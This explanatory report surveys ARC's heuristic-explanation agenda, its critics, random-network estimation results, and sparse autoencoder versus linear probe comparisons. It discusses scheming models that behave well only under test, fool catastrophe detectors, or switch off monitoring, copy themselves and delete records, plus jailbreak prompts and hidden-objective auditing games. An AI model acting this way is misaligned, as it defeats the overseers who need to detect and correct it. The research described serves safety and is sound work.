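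A heuristic explanation is a formal but non-rigorous argument for why a mathematical fact holds. "Both kinds are even" is a very small example, since it tells us how to correct a rough estimate. Mathematicians have similar reasons for believing that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, which nobody has proved. ARC conjectures that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. A neural network is a mathematical function, so the principle would apply to its behaviour too. ARC hopes to use an automatic search to develop the explanation and keep improving it while the network is training. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable to humans, but another program could use it.

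The principle is a bold foundation. Matolcsi found that the Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for it. The conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it to be true. No one has created a general formal language for heuristic arguments, either. ARC made a first attempt in 2022, and by early 2025 it had set the wider project aside to focus on neural networks.

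Another researcher, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, left convinced that ARC was trying to merge statistics and logical proof only because both were useful in the same situations. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed the researcher's mind. If surprising behaviour in a computation always has a reason, some reasons will be proofs and others statistical, so a complete theory would have to handle both. The researcher still expected any very general version of the principle that such behaviour has a reason to fail, because cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behaviour and some true statements have no proof.

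### Two ways to use an explanation

ARC planned to apply explanations to ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers first collect situations in which they trust the outcome, such as ordinary days at the vault. The search then finds an explanation of why the cameras keep showing a diamond on those days. The explanation might be that the locked door keeps the diamond on its pedestal, where the cameras film it. When the AI system proposes a new plan, a program checks whether this explanation also accounts for the predicted footage. If the picture would come from a screen, the explanation fails and the program raises an alarm. Developers don't have to train a reporter or think of screens in advance. The main risk is false alarms, because a new guard or a different lock also changes how the diamond stays safe.

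The other method, low probability estimation, deals with failures too rare to appear in testing. ARC would begin by building a catastrophe detector, C, which examines what a model does and outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The detector could be slow. For example, a team of weaker but trusted AI systems might investigate each action at length. A program would then use an explanation of the model M and the detector together to estimate

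p = E[C(M(x))]

which is the probability that the detector outputs 1 on an input x of the kind the model will meet. Developers would train the model to make this estimate smaller. They could also search for kinds of input that make it larger, much as Redwood's contractors had looked for injuries the classifier missed, but without having to find an actual failure.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked on the theory of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write a public account of ARC's plans, but he kept putting it off because he could not describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood the whole agenda best. After leaving, he wrote about his doubts instead. ARC supported this and pointed readers of its blog to what he wrote.

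He worried most about what ARC calls empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would have to cover the 2008 election and everything that led to it, and none of that is in the network. So the explanation has to include, as an unexplained fact, that the two words go together in the training data. But if the search can include any pattern as an unexplained fact, it can also include the pattern that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. A scheming model would show the same pattern in every test, so the explanation would be useless against it.

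ARC planned to give the search a limited computing budget, set as a percentage of training compute, and a scoring rule that would direct the budget to what mattered most, rather than draw a strict line between these cases. Matolcsi saw no way to solve this problem of capacity allocation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By ordinary standards, the best explanation would derive both facts from gravity. A search that aimed for this might use up its budget reconstructing Newton's physics, which the model did not know, before it reached anything related to deception. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi never understood how to turn this into a procedure.

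He raised a related problem with explanations that rely on goals. People explain why a shop has food by saying that the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, without knowing where the food comes from. An explanation of a complicated world will need steps like this. But "the vault's AI system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true whether the system protects the diamond or puts up a screen, so mechanistic anomaly detection would miss the theft.

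The search also has to track the model from the start of training, which is a practical difficulty because a company might prefer to keep adapting a model it had trained years earlier. Matolcsi thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal, and that it might have to ask the company to start training again.

He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York. His colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, and he gave it about 0%. He still thought the research might produce a useful practical technique by accident, and that it would be unfair to judge ARC more harshly than groups with no plan. He readily admitted that his account may contain mistakes. But it is worrying that after more than a year of long conversations with the people who devised the agenda, he still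 did not understand how its central steps were meant to work.

### ARC's first reply

A researcher still at ARC replied that the objections were good but that the agenda's value did not depend on the whole plan working. A theory of heuristic explanations that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, as a complete account of their mechanisms would be. Matolcsi answered that any such theory would still need to deal with empirical regularities. After thinking it over and consulting others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use of the theory could avoid them, because every model worth worrying about learns from real data. ARC would still begin with networks that do purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, and expected that the remaining problems would then be easier to define. This order makes sense if the mathematical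 and empirical problems are about equally hard, but Matolcsi feared that it postponed the one most likely to make the project fail.

A more optimistic comment compared the search for explanations to ordinary training. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules. Training settles this by reducing the model's errors, and the search might do the same. Matolcsi objected that training only has to find patterns that improve the model's predictions, whereas the search also has to find reliable explanations of scheming, even though this is irrelevant to the model's performance.

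### Competing with sampling

During 2025 ARC gave its research a more measurable target. The aim, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), was now to estimate a network's average output more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. An example shows why this might be possible. Suppose the catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance. If an explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

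10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this by testing the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring the conditions separately would take about three million, and an explanation of why each condition is rare could reduce the number further.

The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the conditions for it are independent. If the conditions are that the model switches off monitoring, copies itself and deletes the records, a single plan could produce all three. The chance might then be close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than if the conditions were independent. A scheming model is a likely source of such plans, so a useful explanation would have to find the common cause. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim as breaking a model down into pieces that are simple and cannot conspire with one another.

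ARC states its target as the matching sampling principle. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. The principle claims that for every kind of network there is an estimator that does at least as well, meaning that

(estimate − true average)² ≤ Var/N

when it has the same computing time and an explanation not much longer than the list of the network's weights. A trivial explanation would simply contain the right answer. To rule this out, ARC requires the same explanation to help with a whole range of questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and applies the limit to the average error.

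The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not managed to define exactly. Roughly, it must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the best available argument implies that its output averages 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator based on sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic one would put it at 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it would still take the unchecked inputs to average 0. This approach makes more sense for a model that may detect when people are testing it than for a coin, because the model's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about the rest of its behaviour. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation would produce the right answer.

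ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks behave almost randomly, leaving little structure for an explanation to use. It expects that a method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure. This expectation is reasonable but unproven. ARC also expects that explaining a network would take about as much computing as training it. Doubling the cost of training would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe, though a company might disagree if its competitors were not spending the extra money.

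Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a finished network were scrambled this way, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by following the network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

### Christiano's answer to Matolcsi

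In 2026 Christiano argued that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's objections. In 2025 ARC was willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this was dangerous, because the model's honesty could then be a brute fact too. ARC's new position is that everything inside a purely computational system needs an explanation. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to calculate that figure more accurately than by playing a set of games.

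Brute facts are still necessary for data from the outside world, but Christiano proposed preferring the simplest ones. A few of a model's weights are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that the model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, because it refers to the whole model. A method that prefers simple facts would therefore take the fact about "Obama" as given and try to derive the claim about good behavior from the model's internal workings.

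He also thought that ARC had mostly avoided the problem of capacity allocation. It now plans a single explanation, about as long as the model, instead of a separate one for each question. This explanation would grow during training and describe the structure the model had learned. It could omit the endless unimportant details, because the estimator could work them out when a question required them. Christiano accepted that a choice remains about which facts to learn from the outside world, and would try to learn roughly the same ones as the model. He also agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI system builds another, ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new one was aligned.

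Christiano acknowledged that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC now has to explain everything a network computes, which it cannot yet do for any network that has learned something interesting. But the new version is easier to refute, unlike a theory that has been saved by restricting it to easier cases. If ARC fails on a network that works entirely inside a computer program, it cannot blame unexplainable facts about the world.

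*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by another ARC researcher who does not claim to speak for the rest, is also open about the gaps. It says that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data but now sees the subject as a series of definite technical questions. It also says that ARC does not have a single substantial, fully understood example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and it calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". Matolcsi, the critic who knew the old plan best, has not assessed the new one. He thanked Christiano for the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

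### Networks that have learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) clearest results concern networks with random weights, which every network has before training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made up only of the simplest kind of layer.

The method, called cumulant propagation, passes a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer. Suppose the inputs are random and the total reaching one unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and calculating this requires no sample inputs. The method makes similar calculations for every unit. It also tracks how units vary together, in pairs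 and in larger groups, because these relationships affect the next layer. Including larger groups usually makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computing.

In theory, for a network with a large number n of units per layer, the method needs only about 1/n as much computing as sampling for the same error. ARC tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its best algorithms outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. A million sampling runs reveal almost nothing about an event that happens once in 100 million. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated such small probabilities with an error of less than 30%.

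These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. They also get worse as networks get deeper. More importantly, a random network has not learned anything, so it contains no plans that could be hidden. ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction, which proves a statement for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are the first case. The next step would be to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In a trained network, relationships among large groups of units can matter a great deal, and the present method would miss many of them. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second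 set of weights was trained.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the first case to the public. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to design better estimators for random networks, using any method within a computing limit. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. Phase 1, with $50,000 in prizes, used 32 layers, which tests ARC's methods where they are weakest. The blogger jamesrahenry puts the total prize money for both main phases at more than $150,000.

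A program can score the entries in this contest, whereas the 2022 contest required people to judge whether an imaginary predictor was a fair objection. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, and the contest could prove it wrong. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes a Phase 1 entry that uses cubature, which estimates an average from a function's values at carefully chosen points, in this case by running the network on selected inputs. The computing limit allowed roughly 65,000 runs, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight. This entry doesn't refute ARC, since better mechanistic methods may exist, but it shows that running the network is still competitive at this depth.

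ARC also wanted to see how much of the work language models could do. Another contestant reported that the models had done almost all of the research for an entry, including a list of 69 rejected ideas. If this approach works, the small size of ARC's staff will matter less. But one reader asked for a second competition on trained networks, and that would be the more important test, because a method tuned to random weights may not help with the next step at all.

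### Whether the goal is the same

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards its method as new but its goal as unchanged. On its website, it still describes the goal of alignment as training powerful models to be helpful and honest, and it presents its work on outperforming random sampling as a step towards formal explanations of what networks do. This is a fair description of ARC's motives, since the people involved still want a method that would work on systems far more capable than their supervisors and still do not trust good behaviour in tests.

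But the specific problem of the vault has received less attention. Mechanistic anomaly detection was the part of the plan closest to it, and ARC now treats this as optional. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, work on it is mostly on hold, and apparently nobody at ARC can explain in detail how it would work. Low probability estimation needs a catastrophe detector, but a model that knows more than the detector could fool it, just as the screen fools the people watching the vault. ARC hopes that an explanation built during training would include whatever facts the model had learned, so that the estimate would reflect them. That would answer the original question, but ARC cannot yet explain the networks involved.

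Matolcsi and Christiano both chose their jobs based on how likely they thought the plan was to succeed. Matolcsi wrote that, given the stakes, he would have had to stay if the probability were much above zero, so he trusted his own judgement and left. He was still in the field when he published his criticism, working at the European AI Office, the European Commission's centre of expertise on AI.

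In 2024 Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He continued to work for the centre one day a week after returning to ARC as executive director. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He argues that many of those methods could fail together because they depend on similar assumptions about how models generalise or on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. If they do, researchers will probably have months or years to find a replacement and will spend much of that time dealing with emergencies, so he would rather look for one now.

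He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also accepts a strong argument against joining ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them badly, in which case researchers would do more good by improving how developers use them. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

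## Sparse autoencoders and the tests they lost

Unlike ARC, most interpretability researchers wanted explanations that a person could read, and from late 2023 many worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. In early 2025 several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks, and simpler methods mostly did better. Because of these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team put aside its research on improving SAEs. People disagree about how much the results count against interpretability in general.

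### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Many of a network's units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find concepts by examining neurons one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so seeing that it is active reveals little about what the model is processing.

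A likely cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) explains the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. Features can share neurons because any one passage of text involves only a few features. For example, Korean text and web requests seldom appear together, so their features rarely interfere with each other.

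Bricken's team at Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition, but the neurons still mixed concepts. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network can predict the next word perfectly after A, but after any other input it must treat three words as equally likely. Its average cross-entropy loss, the error that language models are trained to reduce, is then ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network must treat two words as equally likely after every input, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A with B.

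### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE leaves the original network alone. It is a second, much simpler network that trains on the first one's activations. Its encoder takes a list of activations, x, and calculates how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

This has the same form as an ordinary layer's calculation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

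x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ its direction and c a list of constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers, including the directions, to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

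Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c is zero. The SAE can represent the activations (3, 4) as 3 units of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 units of the third alone. Both representations have a reconstruction error of 0. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the two-feature representation and 0.5 for the one-feature representation, so training favours the one-feature representation. Without the penalty, training would favour neither, and a dictionary with more features than neurons would be useless because it would allow too many representations.

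This penalty also encourages the SAE to underestimate feature strengths. An output of 4.95 units instead of 5 would reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, instead penalizes the number of active features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives Gemma Scope's loss as the reconstruction error plus λ times that number. In the example, the penalties for the two descriptions would be 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the strengths.

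Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, they infer what a feature means from the texts that activate it. They usually have a language model write the description, which can be wrong.

### What researchers expected

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. They thought a good dictionary would let researchers monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably by adjusting features, and identify which properties of a text the network had used in its answer. In the accompanying summary, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside, and thought the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

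Some researchers even hoped that an SAE could accurately list every concept in a model, so that people could check the list for dangerous ones, including dangers nobody had thought of. During 2024 they trained SAEs on much larger models and invented versions that rebuilt activations more accurately with fewer features.

No one had a list of a model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. Most later papers reported reconstruction error, which is easy to measure and improve, but an SAE can rebuild activations well even if its features aren't useful for anything. Practical tasks were therefore the best available test.

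### Detecting harmful requests

The SAEs' main rival was the linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers label some prompts as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on each, and adjust w and b until the predictions match the labels. This requires little computing, but the probe detects only the property that the researchers labelled.

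Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes, which use all the activations, with SAE probes, which use only a few SAE features. They expected the ordinary probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt but thought the SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary probe can exploit any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, whereas a probe restricted to a few features for concepts such as danger or violence should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

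Their test used the nine-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with four jailbreaks, additions designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. One had the model play a character in a coming-of-age show. The team also put alarming text in harmless requests, such as asking how many words the text contained. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks the probes had never seen and new harmless requests, such as repeating a text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words would do badly on this test.

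The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Linear probes scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the final test. No single SAE feature could properly separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features could, and they also did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse on the final test, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

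The SAEs may have done worse because they were trained on the wrong data. Their training used the chat model's activations on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on its conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs on conversations from scratch and, separately, fine-tuned the old ones on conversations. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

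The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the final test. With SAEs given extra chat training, the drop on the final test was still 0.039. So the SAEs lost some information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on those differences, so the probes' near-perfect scores are partly due to the SAEs.

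### More than a hundred datasets

One task could simply have been a bad choice. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Besides ordinary conditions, they tested four difficult ones in which they thought SAEs might have an advantage:

- scarce data, with as few as two examples for training and validation
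- imbalanced data, with as few as 5% of the examples in one class
- noisy labels, with up to half of them wrong
- a change between training and testing, for instance from English to French.

For the first two difficult conditions, they simulated a researcher who tries five standard methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the researcher's options did not improve the final scores on average. In ordinary conditions, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. For noisy labels and changed data, where validation results can mislead, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, the standard kind of linear probe, and again found no advantage for SAE probes.

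In one failure, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" scored a nearly perfect 0.99 at finding that phrase in English sentences. It scored only 0.64 on French sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description fitted the English examples but was too broad.

Kantamneni's team also investigated an earlier Anthropic result in which SAE probes had slightly beaten ordinary ones. Anthropic's probes had used information from the whole prompt, while the team's had used only the end. When the team gave SAE probes the whole prompt, their win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% against a better baseline that could also use the whole prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern. The two lead researchers wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing when they worked harder on the baseline.

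They also compared eight versions of the SAE from about 14 months of development. Newer versions did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence against SAEs than any single failed test, because the newer versions had improved on the field's own measures without becoming clearly more useful for this task.

One reader pointed out that the researchers used the same layer of the network for every task. The model might represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. An ordinary probe can compensate by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few features cannot. One of the researchers replied that this was a fair point but probably would not make much difference.

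### Steering a model

The other main hope was to control models by steering them, which means changing their activations while they write. For example, researchers can strengthen a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge so that the model brings up the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

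Besides prompting and SAEs, Wu and colleagues tested difference-in-means, a very simple method that averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

w = mean(x with concept) − mean(x without concept)

Adding a multiple of w to the activations pushes the model towards the concept, and the same w can serve as a detector. They also tested LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning. The average results were:

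| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The SAEs scored poorly partly because of their feature descriptions. Wu and colleagues chose each feature by its published description, which a language model had written, and they acknowledged that such descriptions often miss abstract concepts. When they chose features using the labelled examples that the other methods had, the detection score rose to 0.917, about the same as that of a method that counts words. But the steering score stayed low, at 0.157.

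Jørgensen and Hansen later showed that better labels could help with steering too. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For several forums, the features they selected steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better. They kept only the 50 best matches in each case, from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, so their result shows only that some features steer well. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging whether SAEs find real concepts, but a company that wants to control its chatbot can still use whichever method works better.

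### What Google DeepMind's team decided

Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening, but did not think those results alone justified a change of direction. They were also influenced by the *AxBench* and Kantamneni results, and by a study in which SAEs did worse than baselines at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The few clear successes seemed to come from narrow or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of code. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where SAEs outperformed other methods.

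The team announced that it was giving lower priority, at least for now, to fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. It suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but it didn't call them useless or tell others to stop working on them, and it expected to keep using them, especially to investigate puzzling behaviour. It advised those who continued to spend less effort on reconstructing activations with fewer features and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. The team turned to other subjects, including models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, and later adopted a broader strategy of choosing problems it could test on current models.

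The evidence behind the decision was not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind post and the Kantamneni paper, and all three comparisons relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs, so an unusual defect in those SAEs would have affected every test. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group, which makes such a defect less likely to explain the results. Members of the Google DeepMind team also disagreed about how much weight the harmful-request experiment deserved.

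### Evidence against SAEs or against interpretability?

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in his own research, objected that some of these defeats should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, not just in SAEs. He judged each case by which method had outperformed SAEs.

His first example was an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and others try to discover it. In a 2025 game that Marks helped run, SAEs helped find the objective. But semantic search over the training data, which matches passages by meaning rather than wording, was also a good baseline. Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability was less necessary, because understanding training data without it had been easier than expected. An investigator without access to the training data would not have this alternative.

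When SAEs fail at their own goals, for example by producing features with no clear meaning, the failure counts only against SAEs. Linear probes are harder to classify. They read a model's activations, so one could credit their success to interpretability, but Marks disagreed in most cases. Researchers who use a probe only to sort prompts, and never examine what its direction means, have not interpreted anything. By this standard, Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that interpretability was unnecessary for detecting harmful requests, although the probe, like an SAE, still relied on the model's internal activations.

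Marks also doubted that the experiment was a fair test of SAEs. He thought that even a perfect SAE, with clear features and nothing missing, might not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar prompts. A reader suggested that this could be because the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE would then find the model's concept, while a linear probe would find whatever best fitted the labels. Understanding the model's concept would help predict what the model does, even if that concept was a poor guide to the labels. On this view, a better test of SAEs would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

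Smith and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. Nanda replied to Marks that he would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because they were poor or because the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In either case, a developer who wants to detect harmful requests should use a probe.

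Defenders of SAEs have a better argument when they distinguish detection from discovery. Every dataset in the probing experiments began with a concept that a person had chosen and labelled, as a linear probe requires. Nobody can train a probe for a danger they haven't thought of, but an SAE might reveal it, as one revealed the question marks. One of Kantamneni's co-authors agreed that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering features, and Nanda thought most of the best applications involved discovery.

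Simple methods have also done well at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features could expose errors in an established grammar dataset, where a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. In another dataset, a feature revealed that AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and human text in a space. Ordinary probes led to the same discoveries once the researchers looked at which sentences or words scored highest. SAEs were still much more convenient, partly because descriptions of their features were already online, and they can separate several clues that a probe would merge into one. These advantages save researchers time but don't make SAEs uniquely powerful.

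Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to discovering unexpected problems. He saw more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. One of his examples was distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people believe, which is the problem ARC posed with its diamond. In an earlier experiment, his team had trained a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies, and it had learned to rely on gender. They identified the SAE features related to gender and removed them, without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but maintained that the answer would be less obvious from the words in harder cases.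 His argument for SAEs is plausible, but it still hasn't been demonstrated on a task where simple methods fail.

### Where SAEs stand in 2026

Google DeepMind's team kept its promise not to abandon SAEs. In December 2025, nine months after the announcement, it released a much larger collection of them for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the collection as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI company, with more than a trillion trained weights. The collection covers every layer of models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights, and has versions for chat models. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict what a layer will do to its input, so that researchers can follow a calculation from one layer to the next.

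The new SAEs use a training method intended to correct some flaws of the first collection. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental research on such tools was a low priority, but hoped others would find them useful. These positions are compatible, since training SAEs for a whole family of models is expensive but the company has already paid for it. A team deciding whether to spend another year improving SAEs needs a much larger benefit to justify the effort than someone who downloads them to investigate a strange answer.

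A 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which has further weakened the hope of finding one true list of a model's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this result but still think SAEs are useful for research, because strengthening a feature and watching what the model does can show whether the feature's label is right. They are less enthusiastic about using SAEs in products, where they regard steering as a controlled way of damaging the model. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts the Gemma Scope 2 collection on its *Gemma-3-12B* page alongside newer tools, including natural language autoencoders.

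## Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team put aside one tool, sparse autoencoders. It could still have tried to reverse-engineer whole networks in some other way, but by December it had given that up as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it would choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It would measure its progress on tasks that researchers can set for today's models, and it called on other interpretability researchers to do the same.

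### What Nanda no longer expects

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, took up interpretability four or five years earlier. He had always heard that nobody could know how neural networks worked, but Chris Olah's research on image networks changed his mind. Olah had found neurons that detected curves and others that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda then studied a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. He examined its weights and discovered that it used trigonometry to add. Finding such an orderly method inside one network made it seem worth learning how far researchers could get with larger ones, though he knew there was a good chance they would fall short.

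In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". He no longer expects interpretability to establish that a model is not deceiving people. Researchers would have to understand so much of the network that the rest was too small to hide deception, and he sees no realistic way to do this. He doubts any other method will provide such a guarantee either, and compares the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

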